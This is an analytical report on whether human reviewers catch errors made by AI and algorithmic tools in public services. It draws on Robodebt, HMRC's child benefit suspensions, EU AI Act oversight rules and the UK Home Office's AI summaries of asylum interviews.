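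An office should check a random sample of unflagged outputs as well as the flagged ones. Reviewers might do very well on the few flagged outputs they receive, so measuring them only on those would not reveal the problem. Sixty randomly chosen unflagged outputs would contain about 10 errors with the default version and about 19 with the step-by-step version.

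## How time, authority and access limit checking

Even a capable reviewer may find it impractical to check an output because of how the office is run. The reviewer may have no time to open the file, may have to give a long justification for disagreeing, or may have no way to see what the software did.

### Targets that leave no time

A small rise in a target can use up most of the time for checking, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose a caseworker has 420 minutes a day and spends 20 minutes on each case, not counting the time to check the AI summary. A target of 15 cases a day leaves 8 minutes for each check, and a target of 18 leaves 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If a reviewer needs an average of 5 minutes to find an error, the search formula gives a detection rate of 80% at the first target and 49% at the second. If the tool is wrong 9% of the time, missed errors would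 rise from 18 to 46 per 1,000 cases. The office's own figures would record a 20% rise in productivity but not the additional missed errors.

Volume targets helped make review ineffective in Robodebt, and asylum caseworkers at the Home Office also work to targets. Heavy caseloads can have the same effect without a formal target. Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency in Wisconsin for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Each supervisor there oversaw about 140 cases, and staff had to complete a 104-item assessment of each foster child every six months. If every case involved one child, a supervisor who spent a minute checking each item would need about 485 hours a year, or 13 full working weeks. Saxena and Guha did not measure how many mistakes supervisors missed, but nobody could have expected them to check every answer.

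### The effort of disagreeing

Avola is a tool that advises caseworkers in a Dutch municipality on welfare eligibility. The municipality lists it in a public register of algorithms, which stresses that caseworkers make the final decision. The August 2026 study *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes how that safeguard could fail. Its eight participants, none of them caseworkers, were four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations.

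A wrong refusal could start with an outdated record in a government database, a problem that one of the ombudsman's researchers raised. If the record still shows a partner who has moved out, for example, Avola may apply the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommend a refusal. The caseworker may trust the recommendation because the software only applies written rules. A caseworker who doubts it may be short of time, and may also have to write a justification for departing from it, which quality assurance staff then examine. If the caseworker follows the recommendation, the claimant loses a benefit they are entitled to.

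The claimant can complain, but a member of the municipal staff said the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. Unless somebody also compares complaints, the municipality may correct one wrong decision without ever finding the fault that caused it.

The participants and researchers arrived at this chain of risks by reasoning. The study reports no real claimant whom Avola harmed in this way. The researchers did not observe caseworkers at work or measure how long a justification takes, and a civil society lawyer raised the concerns about time pressure and the scrutiny of deviations.

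According to the municipality's own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, nobody tracked error metrics. In the part of the form for these metrics, staff had written that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though the municipality can't know this without counting them.

The reasoning about justifications is plausible, because they make it more costly to act on a doubt. Let *p* be the chance, in the caseworker's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *J* be the minutes it takes to justify an override, and *B* the minutes the caseworker would give up to prevent an error. Ignoring any harm from overriding a correct recommendation, the caseworker will override only if

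*p* > *J*/*B*.

If *B* is 60 and a justification takes 5 minutes, the caseworker will reject a recommendation when they think there is just over an 8% chance that it is wrong. If the justification takes 30 minutes, they will reject the recommendation only when they think it is more likely wrong than right. If it takes more than an hour, they will accept a recommendation even when they know it is wrong.

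Requiring approval or written reasons to reject a recommendation may discourage staff less in practice than expected. Call screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label, and they still rejected about a third of them. Written reasons can also help reveal when staff override a sound recommendation out of prejudice. An office could ask for two sentences instead of a report, and review accepted recommendations too, so that caseworkers can't avoid scrutiny by always agreeing.

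### Blame without control

Fear of blame can make staff check more or less, depending on what they expect to answer for. Someone who must answer for a result has a reason to check it. But a caseworker who wrongly overrides a recommendation has made a visible personal choice, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software. Saxena and Guha warn that any decision tool can become a "safe default" for overworked staff who make high-stakes decisions.

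The staff in the study had to answer for poor results, even though a tool they were required to use had taken over much of the decision about a child's care. The tool, CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), began as a structured way for professionals to share information about a child. The state now also used software to turn its 104 answers into recommendations for mental health services and a level of foster care, and to set the rate that foster parents received. Staff knew how to fill in the assessment, but had no training in what to do when the result made no sense. For instance, it might recommend a residential centre that had no free places.

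So staff changed the inputs. One consultant described a child who went into "manic depression" every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. Other staff exaggerated a child's needs because the basic rate was too low to keep a good foster home, or because foster parents demanded the rate they had received for a previous child. The rate fell when a child improved, which penalised the foster parents who had helped most. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the rate without attracting attention.

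Many of these edits may have helped the child, but they made the tool much harder to check. An auditor who compared a recommendation with the recorded answers would find that they matched, and the agency's records would show no override. Some children also went to therapy they did not need, because their exaggerated scores called for it. A director defended the practice, saying that staff "bend" CANS, like any other policy, to "make it work for the people".

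The ethnography covers one agency, and only two of the 20 people interviewed were front-line case managers. It doesn't show how often staff changed scores, but it illustrates why a low override rate can be misleading when staff have another way to get the result they want. If the software had let them record a disagreement and choose a different result, they could have left the original answers intact.

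### Skills that staff lose or never learn

Someone who stops doing a task by hand may become worse at recognising when software has done it badly. Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* that skills fade without practice, although people need them most when the automation fails. A caseworker who reads only summaries gets less practice at picking out what matters in a long file, and needs that skill to notice when a summary omits something important.

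The clearest measurements come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.

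The evidence from public offices is much weaker. In Lyu and colleagues' interviews about AI in British local government, one person said that AI was "eating into critical thinking skills", but this was an opinion about other people's research.

High turnover may be a larger problem, because staff who leave early never gain the skill. Saxena and Guha cite research finding that child welfare workers need about two years to learn the job and that most leave within that time. An office could have staff do a few cases a month without the software. That would give newer staff practice and produce independent answers to compare with the system's.

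### Inputs, prompts and versions that reviewers can't see

Suppose a claimant complains in June about a refusal in March. Between those dates, the supplier updated the rules in the software and another office corrected the claimant's record. The reviewer runs the case again and the software finds the claimant eligible. Without the March inputs and software version number, the reviewer can't tell whether the software, the claimant's record or the caseworker caused the refusal, or whether other claimants are owed money.

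In the Avola study, participants from civil society organisations could not tell from the register whether the municipality's risk assessments still applied to the version in use. The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which mentioned "legal tests" before deployment but did not describe them. The contractor may have tested the software thoroughly, but an ombudsman handling a complaint could not confirm that from the assessment.

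Councils can also depend on a supplier to correct the faults they find. One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study said councils were "at the mercy of vendors", who might not act on feedback promptly. Another described a market with few specialist suppliers, which makes it hard to leave one that is slow or secretive. A council has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can insist on access to logs, notice of new versions and permission to run its own tests. It will also need someone who understands what it receives, but only 2% of staff in local public bodies have a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the UK public sector.

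Sometimes the office doesn't know there is an output to check. Interviewees said council staff used ChatGPT secretly, and one said it had well over a thousand council users a month. If a social worker pastes notes into a personal account and copies the answer into the file, a quality assessor will see ordinary text with no sign of where it came from. Some interviewees blamed caution among senior leaders, because staff who wait too long for an approved tool find their own.

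Protecting privacy can also remove evidence. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two government units in Brazil's Federal District whose staff used free versions of commercial AI tools. Staff removed names and case numbers from what they submitted, and the rules encouraged them to use temporary chats, which suppliers keep for only a limited time. These precautions are sensible, but unless the office saves its own copy, a later reviewer can't see what a colleague asked or what the tool answered.

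### Child benefit and Robodebt

Two well-documented failures show what can happen when an office removes a check. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, matched two sets of data, and Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts automatically. Neither used a system that learns or writes text, but staff need the same things to catch a false match or a false debt as to catch a wrong risk score, including evidence that could contradict the system's result.

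HMRC pays child benefit, which claimants generally lose if they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office used airline data to flag claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The data could not show this reliably because they included people who had cancelled their trips and left out people who had returned by ferry or train. Experienced staff therefore searched payroll tax records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches before HMRC contacted anyone, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

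HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process. Operational staff, analysts and policy officials had agreed to this at a workshop in May. No senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

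HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment manually. But HMRC no longer asked staff to check the record most likely to show that a match was wrong. By October, staff had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC's chief executive told MPs that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of these cases and found about 14,400 of the claimants (61%) eligible (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible. People there often fly abroad and come home through Ireland, so the airline data showed them leaving but not returning.

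The payroll check would have prevented many of these suspensions, but probably not most. HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, which cleared 5,327 people, about 38% of the claimants HMRC had found eligible by April. The check could not clear every eligible claimant because, for example, payroll records don't cover the self-employed. The simplified version was also less strict than the original, so it may have cleared some people who were not eligible. HMRC trained the new staff to do the check within weeks of the problems emerging, which suggests that it could have trained them before the first suspension.

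HMRC was slow to notice the problem partly because it tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it saved, but had no direct measure of what claimants went through. Complaints about child benefit did not rise overall, but phone calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but in the week of 20 October it opened another 5,240 enquiries, the most in any week. In November the Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee, another committee of MPs.

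Robodebt had a different weakness, in that the calculation itself was unsound. Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that, when a recipient did not supply better information, the software spread this income evenly across the fortnights. Officials had previously done more to obtain payslips or contact employers themselves.

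Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. They actually earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 and nothing after that, so the average is wrong for every fortnight and produces a debt they don't owe. A reviewer who checked the annual total and the division would find both correct, and would need payslips or bank records to find the error.

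Front-line review could not have fixed Robodebt even with more time, because the Commission found that the law did not allow the government to raise debts from averages alone. Some staff recognised that the debts were wrong, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had no authority to stop them. She warned the head of her department in 2017, but the government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

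### Rules, training and a named owner

HMRC's second attempt is some evidence that better organisation helps. When it resumed in March 2026, HMRC put the payroll check back at the start and gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. At first it opened only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. A group led by directors now oversees the work.

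By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases. Almost half of the claimants in the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final share may be higher, because eligible people's cases closed sooner in the first rollout, and the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November to 41% by February. But HMRC also added ferry and rail data and excluded several groups of claimants, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better checking. A count of the mistakes the separate team found would be more direct evidence.

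Staff at the Wisconsin agency engaged much more with 7ei, a tool the agency designed itself, than with CANS. They used 7ei to score seven aspects of a child's situation in meetings where experienced colleagues helped newer ones. The agency trained staff in the ideas behind the tool, and had one trained person do the scoring so that everyone else could concentrate on the discussion. However, 7ei tracked changes over time and did not predict anything, so staff had less to check. Staff thought it led to better results for some families, but Saxena and Guha did not measure this.

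Gomes makes the strongest claim for training. Staff in the two Brazilian units took a 20-hour course, followed written rules and reviewed every AI-assisted draft before issuing it. In the second unit, the writer, a supervisor and the signatory each had to review the draft. Average processing time fell by 18.2% in the first unit and by 50% in the second, where annual output rose from 66 to 122 technical reports.

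The units became faster, but these figures don't show whether their reviewers found errors. The first unit reported no problems with AI, which could mean that there were few errors or that nobody noticed them. Gomes held management roles in both units, taught the course and signed the first unit's report. Gomes acknowledges that new leadership and reorganised work could also explain the gains.

Second and third reviews could catch most of the errors the first one missed, or only a few. If each reviewer independently found 70% of the errors that reached them, together they would find 97%. If the first reviewer found 70%, but the other two relied on that review and each found only 10% of the remaining errors, the total would be 76%. The units could find out which case is closer to the truth by planting errors in some drafts and recording who corrects them.

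## What law and policy require of human review

Rules on human review tend to require a person to take part in the decision, but not to specify how many of the system's errors that person must catch. An office can therefore usually meet its legal duties without planting errors in drafts to test its reviewers.

### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known restriction on solely automated decisions. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that deal with human oversight. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict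 solely automated decisions. Green considers this the least demanding of the three approaches in the survey.

The word "solely" is the weak point because an agency could send every recommendation to an employee who has ten seconds to press "approve", and then argue that a person made the decision. HMRC similarly argued that its child benefit suspensions were not automated because staff entered each one manually.

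Some rules require more. The 2021 version of Canada's directive on automated decisions required federal agencies with high-risk systems to have a person intervene during the process and make the final decision. A 2020 Washington State law allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The employee who spends ten seconds on a review might satisfy the Canadian wording but would struggle to meet Washington's.

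Even a person who really does make the final decision can leave the public worse off. Suppose staff decide a case again from scratch whenever they reject an output, and get a share *h* of these cases wrong. The share of all final decisions that are wrong is then

*q*(1 − *s*) + *h*[*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

Both a reviewer who reduces errors and one who adds to them can satisfy a rule that a human must decide. For example, a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases leads to 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 if the office accepts every output. Suppose staff decide a case themselves when they reject the tool's output, and are wrong in 8% of those cases. A reviewer who finds 70% of the tool's errors and rejects 2% of its correct outputs reduces the total to about 9. A reviewer who rejects 10% of outputs more or less at random raises it to 26.

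### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers, which supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither article sets a minimum error-detection rate or a minimum time per case.

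These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as public benefits and asylum, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III rules and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI in regulated products.

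One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider's system follows an official standard, the law presumes that it complies with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers therefore can't yet cite a finished standard to prove that their screens let a reviewer find errors. A public body that buys a system now has to write its own test into the contract.

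The Omnibus also relaxed a duty that already applied to all organisations that provide or use AI, whatever the risk. These organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. One reason the regulation gives for the change is the burden on smaller enterprises. The old wording at least specified a result, although it did not require anyone to test whether staff could find a wrong output. A department could probably meet the new duty by offering a course.

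Another amendment could make system checks easier. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. It gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. Without such data, an office can't compare error rates between ethnic groups. DWP had this problem when it assessed its advances model. The amendment allows offices to make this comparison but doesn't require them to.

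Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite position, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delay the requirements. The sixteen-month delay would give a public body enough time to measure its reviewers' performance on closed cases.

### Tools that only summarise or search

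Duties written for automated decisions may not cover a tool that condenses a file or looks up policy, although the tool affects what the official sees. Suppose a department uses AI summaries in 1,000 cases, and 20 of the summaries omit a fact that should have changed the result. Caseworkers who read only the summaries will get those 20 cases wrong, yet the duties may not apply because a person made every decision.

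The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the high-risk areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, including systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider of a summary tool could argue that a summary is preparatory, but a summary that omits the decisive fact can determine the outcome as much as a recommendation can. Providers who rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, but the Omnibus reduced the information they must give, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Outsiders may therefore learn that a tool exists but not have enough information to judge whether the exemption was justified.

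The EDPS offers a way to close this gap. Where staff rely heavily on a decision-support system's output, it recommends that the organisation presume the process is automated and provide oversight to match. Such a system has usually selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from it before an official sees anything. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS presents this as advice on practice, not as an interpretation of the law, and does not claim that every decision-support system makes automated decisions.

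To apply the presumption, an office would have to know how heavily its staff rely on a tool. An experiment on copies of closed cases would show this better than an override rate. Half the caseworkers would get a correct summary, the other half would get the same summary with one decisive fact removed, and everyone could open the file. If 90% of the first group granted the claim and only 30% of the second did, staff would be relying on the summary in most of these cases. If both groups granted it at about the same rate, staff would be getting the fact from the file.

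### Testing requirements in US agencies

US federal agencies have to follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The office has told agencies to list their AI uses and to adopt risk management standards for those they class as "high-impact", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The US tax agency, the IRS, applies the memorandum through a policy that provides for independent review of high-impact uses and monitoring of their performance. This is closer to requiring proof that the systems work than just requiring a person to decide would be.

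The policy also allows waivers and exempts pilots from the minimum practices. The exemption spares agencies work on tools they may drop, but a pilot is also the easiest time to measure how many errors staff catch, because few cases are at stake and staff still know how to do the work without the tool. An agency that doesn't measure this during the pilot may have no baseline for comparison later.

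In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector for tax administration reported on how the IRS manages AI risks. One of five AI use cases had documents describing how the IRS had tested it, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The inspector learned from interviews that the IRS had been checking its data quality. Managers agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but had not made written procedures a priority.

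Without the missing records, nobody can repeat a test after the supplier changes the model, or find out whether it covered the kind of case a taxpayer is complaining about, but their absence doesn't prove that the tests were poor. Five cases are too few to give a rate for the whole agency. The inspector's finding concerns the data that went into the models, so even complete records might have contained nothing about whether employees notice a wrong output.

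The IRS accepted the recommendations. It said it had already introduced standard procedures for assessing data, and that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses already in operation. Those assessments will come too late to inform the decisions to deploy. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) also reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its uses.

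An agency can't assess a use that it hasn't listed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 did not appear in public reporting because they were too sensitive or counted as research and development. GAO found that the inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones.

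The "high-impact" label matters just as much, because the stricter duties depend on it. The Treasury put the label on one of at least 16 IRS uses that involve information technology, FedScoop reported. That may well be right, since many such tools are never used on a taxpayer's case. But an agency that applies the label too narrowly avoids those duties. The Small Business Administration's inspector said the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Agriculture Department's inspector found that critical AI systems there did not fully meet governance and cybersecurity requirements.

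### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green defines "human oversight" as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is an output check. He argues that policies rely on this check without evidence that it works, and that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do it reliably. Perfect record-keeping by every agency would not answer this objection. Policymakers seldom cite research on whether the check works. The guidance that does, including a 2020 document from the UK's data protection regulator, tends to warn that people rely too much on algorithmic advice.

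If reviewers can't catch a tool's errors, requiring review also makes a faulty tool look acceptable. The agency and its supplier feel safe using it, and when it does harm they can blame the employee who approved the result. On this view, requiring ineffective review is worse than requiring none, because without the requirement somebody would have had to ask whether the tool was good enough.

Green does not want governments to ban algorithms or leave them unsupervised. He proposes two steps before an agency may use one in high-stakes decisions:

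1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and gives evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency must not use it, even with a reviewer.
2. The agency publishes this justification, and can't start until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping for some tools now in use. Many of Green's examples are predictions, such as the risk scores that judges and child protection staff receive, which a reviewer can't check against anything at the time. A reviewer can check a statement against its source, and people in the CSIRO experiment caught most wrong answers when they saw the relevant passages. Some evidence on scores also goes against the claim, since call screeners in Allegheny County compensated for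 many that were wrong. But for omissions and rare errors, research since 2022 mostly supports Green.

His second argument holds even if some reviewers do well. It requires only that an agency assume its reviewers catch errors without ever having measured whether they do. One example is the Dutch municipality that called its errors too marginal to count.

The proposal takes a lot of staff time. Suppose staff get 8% of cases wrong on their own and 5% with a tool. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement, an agency would need about 1,060 cases decided with the tool and another 1,060 without it. At an hour per case, that is more than 2,000 hours of work, not counting the time needed to establish the right answers. The IRS or DWP could easily spare the time, but a small council could not. Councils that buy the same product could share one trial if their cases and working conditions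 were similar.

Requiring proof also favours whatever the agency does now. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If a good tool waits two years for approval, people get worse decisions in the meantime, and nobody asks the staff working without it to prove that they are reliable. Those staff might struggle to prove it, as the disagreement among Miami's immigration judges suggests. This is a stronger reason to run the trial quickly, and to measure staff without the tool as carefully as staff with it, than to skip the trial, because without one the agency doesn't know whether the tool is good.

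Public approval is harder to defend for tools that detect fraud or select tax returns for audit, because a full description could help people evade them. More than half of the IRS's listed uses were left out of public reporting, some because they were sensitive. An agency could still publish the tool's error rate, the reviewers' detection rate and the trial's method without revealing how the model flags cases.

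### Whether good design is an answer

One reply to Green is that most human oversight fails because organisations set it up badly, which is roughly the EDPS's view. The EDPS sets a demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To meet it, the EDPS recommends that systems give confidence scores, explain how they reached a result, and detect cases they can't handle and pass them to an official. A welfare system, for instance, should pass on a case when income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

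Some of these features have done badly in tests, including the confidence scores from one of Yorke's versions and the AI-written explanations in the CSIRO experiment. Handing conflicting records to staff seems more promising, because software can compare two income figures without estimating its own reliability. But this won't help when both records contain the same mistake.

Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers from fields including law, psychology and computer science, published a framework for effective oversight in March 2026, partly in response to Article 14 of the AI Act. They define oversight as deliberate, so an organisation must assign people to it and train them. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. The final column of the table lists possible ways for an office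 to measure them.

| Form of oversight | What people have to do | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the system fails or reaches its limits | Share of the cases it can't handle that reach a person in time |
| Error detection | Recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it | Detection rate and false alarm rate |
| Synergy | Correct wrong outputs and trust right ones, so that the combination does better than either alone | Errors in finished decisions, compared with staff alone and the system alone |

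In the example of the tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer who found 70% of its errors achieved synergy, but the reviewer who objected at random did not, even though that reviewer and the tool together still made far fewer errors than staff working alone.

The framework also shares oversight among people other than the caseworker. Besides those who monitor single outputs and combined results, it includes a compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, for example, the compliance officer might order retraining based on patients' reports. This answers part of Green's complaint, because the safeguard no longer depends entirely on the caseworker. It also resembles the institutional oversight he wants, except that he would let the public refuse the tool before anyone uses it.

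Neither document refutes Green, because a sound design gives an agency reason to expect that oversight will work, but the agency would still have to test it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and accept that people may be unable to oversee some systems. They list what should happen in those cases as an open research question. Green says the agency should not use the system. A less drastic option, for a score that staff can't check case by case, would be to let the agency use it only while random samples show that decisions are better with it than without it, and to make a named official responsible for ending its use when they are not.

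## A case followed through: AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

An asylum interview in the UK can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. A Home Office caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then decides whether the claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript for the caseworker. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, the model that Yorke tested.

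An error in a summary can spread to the policy search. Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that a militia attacked her brother, and later adds briefly that her uncle threatened to kill her for leaving her religion. The summary mentions only the militia. A caseworker who relies on it asks the policy tool about the militia and learns, correctly, that it no longer controls the area. The refusal letter would then accurately quote the policy and part of the interview, but nobody would have considered her strongest ground for asylum. Under UK law, a claim depends on whether the claimant fears persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion, so one missing reason can decide it.

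### A pilot in which specialists screened every summary

The Home Office tried the summary tool in two of its decision-making units, for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight from September. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each phase, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers with a summary took an average of 23 minutes less to review a transcript than those without one, or 32% less time. The caseworkers recorded these times themselves.

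Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Assessors later reviewed a dip sample of finished decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion in each were sound. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

That conclusion covers only summaries that had passed the specialists' check. If the tool had written 1,000 summaries and 90 had been bad, the caseworkers would have seen only the other 910. The pilot therefore gives no estimate of how often caseworkers would detect a bad summary.

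The specialists probably missed some bad summaries. If they found 70% of the bad ones and rejected no good ones, about 13% of all summaries were bad, as were 4% of those that reached caseworkers. But a dip sample would have contained too few bad summaries to show whether caseworkers noticed them.

The comparison was also too small to rule out real harm. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. If assessors had reviewed every case and found about half the decisions sound, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. They reviewed only a sample, so the true margin was wider.

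Ministers and critics both quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so that is about six caseworkers. The other 20 had some reason for confidence, because specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad. A caseworker who learned to trust the tool during the pilot would have had less reason to trust it once this screening stopped.

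The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so Home Office caseworkers had to search for the relevant passages themselves. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, but some caseworkers said the missing references were why they saved little time. In the CSIRO experiment, people who could see the relevant source passages caught most wrong answers.

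The 23 minutes saved also excludes the time the specialists spent screening, even though the pilot measured the quality of decisions made with that additional check. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was small, and its evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously in the early stages, and evaluating it again afterwards.

### What specialists found after the rollout

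The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. Specialists no longer screen every summary, but they have checked a sample. Freedom of information requests made the results public, and Illingworth gives the main figures. Of the 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for.

The checking procedure may explain the 19 missing summaries. A summary goes to a second review if it fails or if a specialist flags it. There were 56 second reviews but only 45 failures, so at least 11 summaries went to a second review without failing. Those 11 may be among the missing 19, and the other eight may have been waiting for a result. This is a guess, which the Home Office could confirm or correct by publishing the result for each summary.

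The failure rate depends on how one treats the 19. The intervals below assume that the Home Office chose the summaries at random.

| How to count failures | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 203 summaries | 45 | 22% | 16% to 28% |
| Share of the 184 with a pass or fail | 45 | 24% | 18% to 31% |
| Failed the second review, as a share of all 203 | 30 | 15% | 10% to 20% |

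If all 19 turned out to be failures, the rate would be 32%.

The second reviewers failed only 30 of the 56 summaries they received. If those 56 included all 45 original failures, they disagreed with the first reviewer about at least 15. Home Office specialists therefore do not always agree on what a bad summary is, even with a marking form. The second review also seems to have skipped most of the 139 summaries that had passed, so it could correct mistaken failures but would rarely find an error that the first reviewer had missed.

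As Open Rights Group points out, the failure rate is higher than in the pilot, up from 9% to 22%. This doesn't show that the tool got worse, because the specialists had changed what counted as a failure. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Since the rollout, a summary fails if the specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency.

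One of the current form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth reports that specialists score relevance, but that a low score cannot make a summary fail. A specialist could still fail the summary in the militia example for not being useful, but another might find it good enough for orientation because it is accurate, readable and about the right person.

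Adding usefulness as a ground for failure could have raised the failure rate, and dropping omissions could have lowered it. To find out whether the tool had changed, the Home Office could score the same 203 summaries by the pilot's criteria. Knowing whether the cases were similar would also help, since the pilot took place in only two units.

Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of the summaries. The percentage is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. It is based on an estimate of 70,000, which assumes four months at an average of 17,515 cases a month. But the tool went live at the end of April, only a little over three months before the end of July. That would mean about 55,000 cases and a share of nearly 0.4%. If the tool wrote fewer summaries than that, the share would be larger still.

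A random sample of 203 is enough to show that failures are common, whether the tool wrote 20,000 summaries or 70,000, so the share sampled matters less than it seems to. But the sample is too small to reveal problems for particular groups. A nationality that made up 5% of claimants would account for about ten of the 203 summaries.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 22%, seven reports would cover every failure only if the tool had written about 32 summaries, and the specialists alone found 45 failures. The number of reports doesn't show whether caseworkers missed the other bad summaries or noticed many of them and worked from the transcript instead, much as call screeners in Allegheny County made up for wrong scores for two years without anyone diagnosing the fault.

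### Where the saved minutes come from

The Home Office's main safeguard is a rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Norris (2026), the minister responsible for asylum at the time, stated this rule in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. If caseworkers follow it, a bad summary should do much less harm, because any fact it omits is still in the transcript.

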